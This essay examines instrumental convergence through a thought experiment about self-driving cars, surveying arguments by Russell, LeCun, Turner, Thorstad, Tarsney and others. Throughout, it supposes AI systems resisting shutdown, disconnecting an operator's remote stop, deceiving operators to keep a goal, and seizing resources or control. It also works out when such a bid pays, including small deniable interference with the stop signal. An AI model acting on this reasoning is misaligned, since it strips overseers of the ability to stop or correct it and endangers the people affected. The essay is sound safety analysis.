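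Even a car whose goal is a single trip could still have a reason to seek control. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine could pursue the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A car with the goal of making the best possible trip would raise the same problem. A service therefore needs limits on the time and money it may use as well as on its subject, and Drexler says that service tasks must finish without undue cost or delay.

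People could also discard these limits. Drexler describes a system trained by reinforcement learning, with access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. A transport company would make a similar mistake if it gave one system control of all its operations and rewarded it for total passenger-kilometres. Drexler doubted that training one system on radically different tasks would bring any compelling advantage. He now appears partly wrong, since a single language model can hold a conversation, write software and do advanced mathematics. But his case for safety depends more on the tasks people assign than on how many tasks one system could perform, so a company could still use a very general model and give it only bounded work.

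### Goals that do not call for everything

The services model is meant to work without a powerful agent that has goals in the world. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who writes for the AI Impacts project, considers what would follow if future systems did have goals. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) Grace lists gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe. One is that "goal-directed" can mean several things, only some of which imply a drive to control the universe.

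Grace begins with a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes. She agrees that for many such measures the agent would soon become interested in controlling everything, because nearly any resource would help it at least a little. But she notes that a maximiser might have a goal it can easily satisfy, or care only about the near future. A car that cared only about the transport it provided in the next hour would gain nothing from a plan to take over the electricity market that took months. A car with one passenger to deliver might quickly run out of anything worth improving, although this depends on how its score treats small remaining doubts about whether the passenger has arrived.

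No physical machine can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. Grace calls real systems that push towards a goal "pseudo-agents" and places them on a spectrum, which she illustrates with thermostats. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer one also controls the windows. A system much further along the spectrum keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing its owner's culture and building a mining empire. All three push the room towards the same temperature, so we could know that a car reliably pushes towards transport without knowing how far it would go to get it.

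Near the modest end, she imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The car's rules might include braking when the light is red and slowing down when the road is wet. With enough well-chosen rules, it could deliver passengers dependably. But it would not search for ways to provide transport, so it would not come up with strange new ones. It would also have no tendency to redesign itself unless a rule led it to.

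Some theorists expect that systems would not stay so modest. Inconsistent preferences put a system at a disadvantage, so an intelligent one would have reason to make them consistent and might gradually become more like a maximiser. Grace responds with the example of a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and decides to value the two equally. Its preferences still run in a circle, because it now ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with pears, and pears above apples. She concedes that most attempts to fix inconsistencies probably turn out better than this, but argues more broadly that the pressure towards consistency is finite, and that one would have to know how strong it is before concluding that it would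 turn a useful traffic system into a dangerous one.

Commercial incentives are also mixed. Customers would like to give a system an objective and let it work out the strategy, which favours strongly goal-directed machines, but they would not like the side effects if maximisers are as destructive as the pessimists believe. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and a taxi firm would presumably want the same from its cars. She pictures an economy in which some AI systems direct traffic and others try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. These systems plan and make forecasts, but they behave like someone doing a job. They don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because people didn't design them to behave that way.

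The specialist car is close to Grace's bundle of rules, and the one-trip car has the kind of goal that she expects an agent to satisfy easily. The open-ended car is harder to defend because it is defined as ranking its actions by the expected amount of transport, and Grace agrees with the pessimists about maximisers of that sort. But she disputes that anyone would end up with that car. A manufacturer might ask for as much transport as possible and get a machine that merely behaved like a conscientious transport manager.

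Whether a superintelligent machine could work this way is uncertain. To outperform the best people at nearly all tasks, it would have to find solutions nobody had foreseen, and a fixed set of reflexes seems poorly suited to that. Grace herself says that humans may not be very far along the spectrum towards maximisers, yet already seem enough like them to be alarming.

### Driving skill and other skills

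To take control of anything besides its own driving, a car would need other skills. Practice at merging onto a motorway does not teach a system to persuade an official, trade shares or break into a computer, because those tasks have very little in common with merging. A system that had learned only to drive could not buy a road-building firm even if it wanted to.

Grace makes a related point in a more recent and less formal piece, an interview with herself about self-driving cars. The interviewer suggests that anyone who fears AI as much as she does should not be cheering for self-driving cars. Grace replies that she does not want to empower AI agents, but that self-driving cars are "narrow and not much like entities that can be empowered". As she understands it, people could have perfectly good self-driving without using risky AI.

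Money, authority or trust gives a person or an organisation power if they can use it. A robotaxi could do nothing with its fares, which go to the company that runs it. The company also decides where its cars pick people up. On the evening that prompted the interview, Grace wanted a robotaxi home from the airport, but she couldn't order one there through Waymo's app or Tesla's, so she went home with a human driver.

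She is not completely confident in the distinction. She says maybe she should oppose the cars after all, because she is unsure how to define which entities people should not empower.

The argument from skill is very strong for the specialist car, and it requires no assumption about what the car wants. It does not apply to the one-trip car or the open-ended car, which by definition also have the other skills.

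A specialized system can also become more general. Drexler remarks that software trained only on roads may fail to anticipate a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A manufacturer that wanted a safer driver might therefore give it a wider understanding of how people behave. The car would need to know much more than why children chase balls to deceive a regulator. But as it learns more about people and institutions, its ignorance becomes a weaker safeguard, and its harmlessness depends more on its goal.

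### How common the view is

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, most of them chosen from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would be dangerous because they would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. Gates illustrated the argument with an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and leaves awkward information out of its one-page memo.

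Of the 91 researchers who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 51 called it invalid at some point, so at least 15 did both. These figures are approximate, because one person categorized most of the answers and nobody systematically checked the work.

Two reasons were especially common among people who rejected the argument. Some expected humans or other AI systems to provide enough oversight. Others thought that nobody would design the loss function, the formula that scores a system's errors during training, in a way that created the incentive or let it cause trouble. The car's score, for example, might ignore everything that happens after the passenger gets out. Leaving survival out of the formula would not be enough, because Gates's AI executive has no survival goal either.

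Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in AI how far they agreed with nine statements about it, based on 42 of Gates's interviews. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Roughly one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and about two thirds of the participants were academic researchers. Of those who answered, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. People who held one of these beliefs tended to hold the other. Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

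Fifty-one per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. LeCun denies that they will. The result is weak evidence of how many experts accept instrumental convergence, which does not require such drives.

Most of them (63 per cent) had never heard of the term or knew only the name. Field's abstract says 21 per cent had heard of it, but the detailed results give that figure as the share who knew it well or fairly well. Of the respondents familiar with the idea, 29 per cent expected AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

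Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and concern fits this explanation, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, and some received one by Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI, but opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't suggest that unfamiliarity was the main reason for scepticism.

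Neither Gates nor Field asked about a machine with one narrow job. Some experts who accepted the general argument might make an exception for a car, and some who rejected it may have been picturing a machine much like a car.

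## The case that the car might seek control

Someone can accept most of what LeCun and Zador wrote about elephants and orangutans and still worry about the car. The worry depends only on the premise that more power often brings more transport, which would give even a car with w = 0 a use for power. The car doesn't have to be ambitious or afraid of being scrapped.

The argument usually starts with Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who in 2008 described several "basic AI drives" that he expected in almost any advanced system. Bostrom quotes his definition of a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". If Omohundro is right, a manufacturer could still build a car without these tendencies, but only by taking specific steps to remove them. Giving the car a narrow purpose would not be enough.

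### What a transport goal gives the car reason to do

Bostrom's point about survival applies to the car with an open-ended goal. This car has a reason to stay in service because it cannot provide any more transport once its owner scraps it.

He adds that a program can survive by copying itself or moving to another machine, so it may have little reason to protect any particular body. The car could let its chassis be crushed if a copy of its software, with the same goal, kept driving elsewhere.

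The car would be less willing to accept an update that changed its goal, since, as Häggström argued, it would judge the new goal by the old one. Bostrom considers keeping the goal even more fundamental than surviving. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) warn in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that if the operators had made a mistake in writing the goal, the system could have an incentive to deceive them to keep them from correcting it.

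*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes this part of the argument. It holds that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. On this view, a car that gave up the goal of transport at noon would not be irrational to stand idle at one o'clock. That may be right about what counts as irrational, but it is less useful for predicting what the car would do. A car that chooses actions by how much transport it expects them to produce would decide about the update before noon, while it still has the old goal.

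Resources also matter, because electricity, vehicles, road space and computing power all help to move people. Even a car that cared about only one city might seek resources elsewhere. Bostrom argues that an agent with such a local concern could use them to compute better plans for the place it cared about or to defend it. It would keep gathering them as long as the benefit outweighed the effort, and he expects the effort needed to fall steeply as technology improves.

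He also says the argument fails when gathering more resources isn't worth the effort, which may be the case for an agent that has no easy way to get them or is surrounded by rivals of similar ability. A superintelligent car released into today's economy would start in roughly that position, since it would have no money of its own and every charger would already have an owner.

Bostrom also lists better technology and better reasoning, again only as far as they are useful. His example of an animal that needs less intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

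Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), treats all of these as incentives to gain and keep power. He is concerned that they make a capable agent an adversary of anyone who wants to stop it. A car that merely has a broken sensor may kill someone, but it does not try to prevent people from towing it away.

### Russell's coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook, and Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others argued with him in the comments. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A robot gets its only reward from fetching coffee. A nearby human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off,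 and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot's optimal plan would necessarily include pressing the button, although nobody had given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

The one-trip car can face the same problem. It scores 1 if the passenger arrives and 0 otherwise. There is a probability p that a remote operator will stop the car before it arrives, but the car can send a command that disconnects the operator's stop. If nothing else can go wrong, the car's expected score is 1 − p if it simply drives and 1 if it disconnects the stop first. If p is one in a thousand, those scores are 0.999 and 1. The difference is tiny, but the score includes no penalty for disconnecting the stop, so the car disconnects it.

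Suppose the command might set off an alarm that ends the trip, with probability q. Disconnecting the stop is then worth 1 − q, and the car does it only if q is smaller than p. If the alarm catches one attempt in a hundred, disconnecting gives 0.99, which is less than 0.999, so the car leaves the stop alone. Russell's conclusion follows in the problem he defined, where pressing the button carries no penalty. For a real car, it would depend on what the operator was likely to do and how well the company guarded the stop. Greater intelligence would probably increase the risk, since a more intelligent car could find ways to disconnect the stop that were less likely to set off the alarm.

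None of this applies to the specialist car, which does not know that the operator exists.

### LeCun's five replies

LeCun told Bengio that he understood the argument. He gave five reasons for thinking it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

He began by pointing out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee, and anyone can then turn it off. Nobody in the exchange disputed this. That is somewhat reassuring about the one-trip car, although in the toy problem the car disconnects the stop before it arrives. The open-ended car always has another trip to make, so it always has a reason to stay on.

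LeCun also said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give such a machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He later compared this to building cars without brakes. Russell replied with the example of Facebook, where LeCun then worked. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell pointed out that it must therefore have started with the wrong objective, on a platform that reached billions of people. Another participant, Richard Mallah, added that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a system before they get it right. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed with LeCun on the main point. She thought it would be odd to build a coffee-fetching machine that could kill people without also teaching it that coffee is not worth a life, but she acknowledged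 that teaching machines such priorities was still a research problem.

LeCun thought the Facebook story supported his third reply, that only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add new terms to an objective that turned out badly. Facebook had seen side effects and changed the objective. Russell granted that the reset was fortunate. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. The participants said little about a further difficulty, that the car has a reason to keep its goal. If p is the chance that the operator rewrites the car's objective mid-trip, the calculation in Russell's problem gives the same result. The ability to update the objective is therefore a safeguard only if it works on a car that has a reason to avoid the update.

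His fourth reply was that physics limits even the most intelligent machine. Its size and its needs leave it open to physical attack, and even a virus, which has no intelligence, can kill a person. No one answered this directly. It is a good point about cars, which are large and need to recharge, but a weaker one about software that could move to another machine, as Bostrom expects advanced agents to do.

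Last, LeCun proposed building a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He said it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador similarly suggested a force of "protector robots". Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the defenders would carry weapons and might have badly chosen objectives themselves. LeCun replied that they would resemble police officers with authority over AI systems only. He gave no evidence that specialised machines always win, and a machine specialised in stopping cars might do badly against a car that resisted in other ways, such as by hiring a lawyer.

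Zador objected to the word "optimal". Killing people invites retaliation, so a robot that was not omnipotent would run a serious risk by trying it. An omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared the murderous plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. Russell answered that pressing the button *was* optimal in the problem he had defined, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the outcomes researchers were trying to avoid. Zador's point about retaliation amounts to saying that q is usually larger than p, which may well be true. But he concedes much of the argument with his force field example, because the car could take control of its own off switch without hurting anyone.

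LeCun also held that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. In a decision problem, a means has exactly as much weight as the difference it makes to the goal. For the car that difference was only 0.001, but it was enough because nothing else in the score opposed it. A safeguard term that added 0.01 for leaving the stop connected would have reversed the decision. LeCun is right that this safeguard is easy to write, but Russell is worried about the safeguards that nobody thinks to include.

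Bengio concluded that the disagreement was entirely about whether people can handle mismatches between what they want and a machine's objective. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell would not.

### Resources in places the car does not care about

Russell's problem has one robot, one human and one button. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a larger model to test Omohundro's claim about resources. It divides the world into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent allots some of its resources to each region, and what it can do there depends on the amount. Its final score is the sum of the regions' scores, and it follows the plan with the highest total.

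Benson-Tilsen and Soares are most interested in regions to which the agent is indifferent, where nothing that happens changes its score. Suppose the car cares about the roads and is indifferent to the farmland beside them. In the model, it leaves the farmland alone only if nothing there is useful to it. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that uses some resources but replaces them, as a solar farm replaces the energy used to build it. If such a plan exists for the farmland, and the resources gained would let the car do better on the roads than it could without them, then *every* optimal plan takes resources from the farmland.

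Another theorem covers a car that cares a little about the farmland. Suppose the car can score 900 points using the roads alone and 1,000 with energy from the farmland, and the farmland's condition can change its score by at most 50. Since 1,000 is more than 900 + 50, every optimal plan still exploits the land. If the farmland's condition could change the score by up to 200 points, the theorem would no longer guarantee this. A safeguard term of the kind LeCun recommends therefore has to be large enough to outweigh whatever the car could gain by overriding it.

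An agent that cares about a region may still change it. In one example from the paper, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit for energy and use that energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. Its aim is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more. As long as there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns nearly all the bits in a region it is indifferent to. In a region it cares about, it turns bits into 1s or burns them until at most one 0 is left. Both outcomes would be bad for anyone who lived in the region and liked it the way it was.

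Other writers had predicted that very capable machines would trade with people or would find so much energy in space that they would ignore the Earth. In the model, the agent trades only while trading gains it more resources than taking does. Plentiful resources elsewhere do not protect the farmland either, because the agent can collect both unless stripping the farmland uses more resources than it yields.

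Most of this follows quickly from the assumptions. In the model, extra resources never harm their owner, and the agent always finds the best plan, however hard it is to compute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that no real system could plan this well, and that their theorems will seem trivial to people who already found Omohundro convincing. The model's treatment of rivals is also crude. The farmers are part of the farmland, and they can resist only if the modeller writes their resistance into that region's rules. Still, the argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a powerful maximiser would ignore people *because* it did not care about them.

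### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues take a different approach. They fix the environment and consider many possible goals within it. To measure the power of a state, they take a reward function and work out the best score that an agent starting there could achieve. They repeat this for many reward functions and average the results. In symbols,

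POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best total reward available from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer change it. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an operator has asked the car to shut down. The car can comply and stay in the state Off, or it can carry on, choose North, South or Depot, and stay there. Suppose also that each of these four outcomes has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Shutting down gives the car an average reward of 1/2. If it carries on, it can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so carrying on gives it more power.

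Carrying on is also the better choice under most reward functions. The simplest ones give 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. There are four of these, and carrying on is better under three of them. The proportion is the same for any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0. These can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, so shutting down is best in those six and carrying on is best in the other 18. If carrying on could lead to 999 outcomes instead of three, shutting down would be best in only one assignment out of a thousand.

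Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function, reshuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the reshuffled versions favour each action. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options another action offers. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the agent can reach these options, at least as many versions favour the first action as the second. Models often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will tend to avoid it. This tendency has little to do with the official goal. In Pac-Man, for example, if a ghost is waiting to the left, most reward functions over the game's states make it better to go right, even though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring system.

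The action that gives an agent more power is not always the best choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the more powerful option is optimal for only a third of reward functions. A simple road layout gives the same numbers. From a ring road, the car can reach any of three towns, while a direct road reaches only two of them, but sooner. The ring road leaves more options open, but two times out of three the best town is on the direct road, so the direct road is the better choice.

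The theorems apply to optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but have not proved it.

### A goal that somebody chose

A carmaker chooses rewards deliberately rather than at random. It could assign the 10 to Off whenever the operator asks for a shutdown, and the 18 assignments that favour carrying on would then be no evidence of how that car would behave. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to write a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

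Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into a general objection. An agent acts on its own values, so what it would do with reshuffled values matters only if it could easily have ended up with them. He gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding other possible crimes, such as blackmail or murder, increases the number of reshuffled versions of his values that favour some crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit one. In the same way, the count of 18 to 6 is evidence about the car only if the process that produced the car could easily have resulted in any of the 24 deals.

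Another of Thorstad's objections uses a place called Dreamland, where an agent can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. Suppose the manufacturer replaces Off with a sleep mode containing nine such states. Nine of the 12 outcomes are now in sleep mode, so three quarters of the deals favour going to sleep. If counting outcomes predicted what the car would do, the manufacturer could get it to accept sleep mode just by adding more states to it. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. If so, the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and counting them is not a good reason to think the car would resist shutdown.

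This seems a serious problem for any forecast that rests on the count, but it does not affect Russell's argument, which involves no counting. Russell's robot has one known goal, and a human could prevent it from achieving that goal by switching it off. The open-ended car is in the same position. Its score is total passenger-kilometres, and Off adds none, regardless of how many other goals would have favoured Off.

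Thorstad is also optimistic about the values that superintelligent systems would have. He thinks such a system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that eliminating itself would be better than disempowering humanity. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model does not read a careless instruction as permission for anything, but weaker evidence of how a system would act during a long task. And if a car by stipulation values only transport, recognising the right answer would give it no motive to do the right thing.

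### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad thinks the phrase "instrumental convergence" covers several claims of very different strength. One is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim, which does not follow from the first, is that those agents will pursue power. Neither claim implies that they would pursue so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity, as the argument for catastrophe requires.

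Thorstad uses money to show that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The car in the thought experiment has no other values to hold it back, so it would rob the bank if doing so enabled more journeys than it prevented. A car that a company actually sold would presumably have several aims, including obeying the law, and would be more like Thorstad.

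Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it takes for an action to "promote" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* contends that neither of two kinds of account in the philosophical literature supports the conclusion that such systems would be dangerous. This raises doubt about whether seeking control would even be useful for the car's goal, but the thought experiment largely settles that question by stipulating that the car ranks actions by expected transport.

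It is much harder to show that the car would take control of the world than that it would seek some power. In the small graph, carrying on kept open two journeys and a parking space, none of which was a takeover. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, but they present this as a conjecture. They also say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power, as they define it, would disempower others.

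In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers the question for agents whose desires are random. He finds that instrumental rationality biases such agents, for example towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their own desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but does not think this leads to domination. Disempowering people could close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. For example, a car that took over a city and wrecked its economy would have fewer passengers. Even an agent inclined to preserve its options need not do everything it can to keep them.

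Tarsney wrote partly in answer to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Gallow had warned that some definitions of power, such as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, make power useful by definition. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about for different outcomes. If a new position lets the agent do everything it could do before and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the new position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might do, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Staying switched on roughly fits the first case, because a car that is on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off.

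Real choices are rarely so simple, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what a random agent will do. Suppose an evening has four possible outcomes. One option lets the car rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. A car that wants only to avoid a crash is certain to succeed with the first option, by ruling out the crash, but has a 5/6 chance with the second. A car that wants only to reach the airport has a 1/3 chance with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. Which option is more "powerful" depends on the car's goal, so we can't predict its choice here from the general argument alone.

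He sees an exception when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Such a chance would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless seeking that power meant giving up a great deal or they already expected to do nearly as well without it. In a world with many strong competitors, where no agent has a realistic chance of such power, the convergence argument may be of relatively little use for predicting how an agent will behave. The open-ended car is therefore much more worrying if it is far more capable than everything around it than if it is one of many superintelligent systems that watch each other.

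Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He does not claim that real AI agents will have random or nearly random goals.

He also leaves open how far gaining power for oneself means taking it from others. In his example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested. Each of them has complete power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the rest. A car could likewise get much of what it might want, such as a better map or a faster charger, without taking power from anyone. But the car cannot guarantee that it will complete its trip if the operator can always stop it remotely, and if the car can prevent the stop, the operator has lost control of it.

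In Russell's problem, though, once the one-trip car has disconnected the stop, its expected score is exactly 1, and taking over the rest of the city would not raise that score.

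## How the scope and time limit of the goal change the answer

In Russell's problem, only the operator's stop could prevent the trip. On a real road, a tree might fall or a drunk driver might run a red light, and a car that controlled the whole city could prevent some of these accidents too. Whether that control would help the one-trip car depends on how much could still go wrong with its trip and how likely a takeover attempt is to ruin it. Weighing the same two risks gives a very different answer for the open-ended car.

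### One calculation for several goals

Suppose the car always picks the plan with the highest expected score, and that a bid for control either succeeds or leaves the car with a score of zero because its owners scrap it. Let q be the probability that the bid succeeds (for Russell's robot, q was the chance of setting off an alarm), N the score the car expects without control, and C the score it expects with control. The bid's expected score is q × C, so the car seeks control if q × C is greater than N, which means q must be greater than N/C.

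If the one-trip car already has a 99.9 per cent chance of delivering its passenger, N is 0.999. Since C cannot be more than 1, q must exceed 0.999 for a bid for control to improve that chance. Even a bid with a 99 per cent chance of success would make the passenger less likely to arrive.

Suppose the open-ended car could provide ten times as much transport if it controlled the city's roads, factories and power stations. N/C is then 0.1, so the car would try to take control if it had an 11 per cent chance of success, even though it would most likely fail and be scrapped.

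Greater capability raises q. Suppose three increasingly capable cars have a one in a million, 20 per cent and 99.95 per cent chance of succeeding in a bid for control. The second and third would make the bid if they had the open-ended goal, but only the third would if they had the one-trip goal. Capability can also raise N. If the third car drove so well that it was 99.99 per cent certain to arrive without the bid, it would not make one.

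Control adds at most 0.001 to the one-trip car's score, so bounding the goal removes most of the gain from seeking control. But, as with Russell's robot, even a gain of 0.001 is enough if nothing in the score counts against seeking control. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to Minsky's theorem-proving machine, whose probability of success falls if it lets people use resources for anything else.

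Assuming that a failed bid leaves the one-trip car no chance of arriving in time also makes the car look safer than it is. Suppose the operator only delays the car briefly after a failed bid, so that it still has a 99 per cent chance of arriving in time. The bid is then worth q + (1 − q) × 0.99, which is more than 0.999 once q exceeds 0.9. If failure didn't reduce the car's chance of arriving in time, any chance of success would be enough to justify a bid. A car with a bounded goal is therefore much more likely to try something small and deniable, such as interfering with the signal from the remote stop, than to attempt a coup.

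The wording of the goal also matters. "The passenger reaches the station" has no deadline, so the car could spend a year making the route safer while she waited at home. If the goal is for her to arrive by six this evening, any bid for control has to succeed before then. "The passenger is at the station" is worse than either, because the car would have a continuing reason to stop her from leaving. Limiting where the goal applies may also help. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* observes that goals which add up value wherever it occurs favour expansion to distant galaxies, whereas a local goal that accepts a good-enough result might not.

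### When later trips count for less

The γ in Turner's formula for power is a discount factor, which here multiplies each reward once for every day that passes. If γ is 0.99, a trip tomorrow counts for 99% as much as a trip today, and a trip in 69 days counts for about half as much.

Suppose the open-ended car provides one unit of transport a day forever. Its total score is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Suppose it could instead spend 365 days taking control, making no trips in that time, and then provide ten units a day. If the attempt were certain to succeed, the total would be 10γ³⁶⁵/(1 − γ). Dividing the first total by the second shows that the attempt has the higher expected score only if its probability of success, q, exceeds 1/(10γ³⁶⁵).

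When γ is 0.99, γ³⁶⁵ is about 0.026, so control is worth only about a quarter as much as ordinary driving, and the bid would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. When γ is 0.9999, γ³⁶⁵ is about 0.964, and q has to exceed only about 0.104 for the bid to be worthwhile. The table sets N at 1 for all the open-ended goals.

| Goal | Score without control (N) | Score with control (C) | The bid pays when |
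|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 0.999 | 1 | q exceeds 0.999 |
| As much transport as possible, no discounting | 1 | 10 | q exceeds 0.1 |
| The same, γ = 0.9999, after a year without trips | 1 | 9.64 | q exceeds about 0.104 |
| The same, γ = 0.99, after a year without trips | 1 | 0.26 | never |

The answer changes when γ is about 0.9937, which means the value of transport halves with every 110 days of delay. Few companies discount the future that steeply. If the value halved every three years instead, a bid for control would be worthwhile once q exceeded about 0.126.

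A more capable car might also take control faster. If it needed 30 days instead of 365, the attempt would be worthwhile at a q of about 0.135, even with γ at 0.99.

Discounting protects against a bid for control by making the car reluctant to give up trips now for trips later, so the protection disappears if seeking control doesn't require giving up any trips. Suppose the car drives normally for a year while it quietly prepares, then makes its bid. It provides the same transport during that year whether it prepares or not. After that, it has to choose between one unit a day for certain and a chance q of ten units a day. The discount factor shrinks both by the same proportion, so q again has to exceed 0.1 for the bid to be worthwhile, whatever γ is.

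A hard time limit is much stronger, because control gained after the deadline adds nothing, however little effort the preparation takes. Grace compares this to a timed game of chess, in which a person who mainly cares about winning that game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. She also suspects that companies have limited reason to train AI systems with very long-term goals, since people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred. But even a goal with a horizon of two or three years leaves time to take control and benefit from it.

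### Harm that the objective leaves out

None of these sums includes a term for the other people in the city. If the car's takeover closed the hospitals, neither N nor C would change unless the closures affected transport. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a warning from Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly make an agent indifferent to everything else, so the agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

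Let H be the harm that a bid would do, and k the weight that the objective gives to harm. The car now does better by making the bid if q × C − k × H is greater than N. If k is zero, the harm makes no difference, however large it is. If k is positive, the weight needed to prevent the bid depends on the goal. Even if success is certain, the one-trip car won't make the bid once k × H exceeds 0.001, while the open-ended car, with N at 1 and C at 10, will make it unless k × H exceeds 9. Designers could therefore underweight harm by much more without causing a bid if the goal were bounded.

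### Giving each extra kilometre less value

A designer could keep the open-ended goal but make each additional kilometre count for less than the one before. Let T be the car's lifetime transport, scaled so that T = 1 without control and T = 10 with it, and let the score be 1 − e^(−4T). The car scores 0.982 without control and almost exactly 1 with it. More transport still raises the score, but q must now exceed 0.982 instead of 0.1.

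*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training systems to treat money and computing power in this way. In its example, an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If the AI valued every unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. If it instead scored outcomes as 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, about $394 would be enough, even if it thought there was only a 51 per cent chance that people would pay.

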